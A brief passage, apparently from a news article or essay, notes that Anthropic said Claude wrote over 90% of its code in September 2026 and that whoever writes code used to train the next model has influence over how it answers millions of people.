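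The line is also hard to draw inside the AI companies. Anthropic said Claude wrote over 90% of its code in September 2026 and was speeding up the development of the next model. Writing software is on Amodei's list of tasks, but when the software helps train the next Claude, whoever writes it has some influence over how that model will answer millions of people, including bank customers who never see the system prompt.
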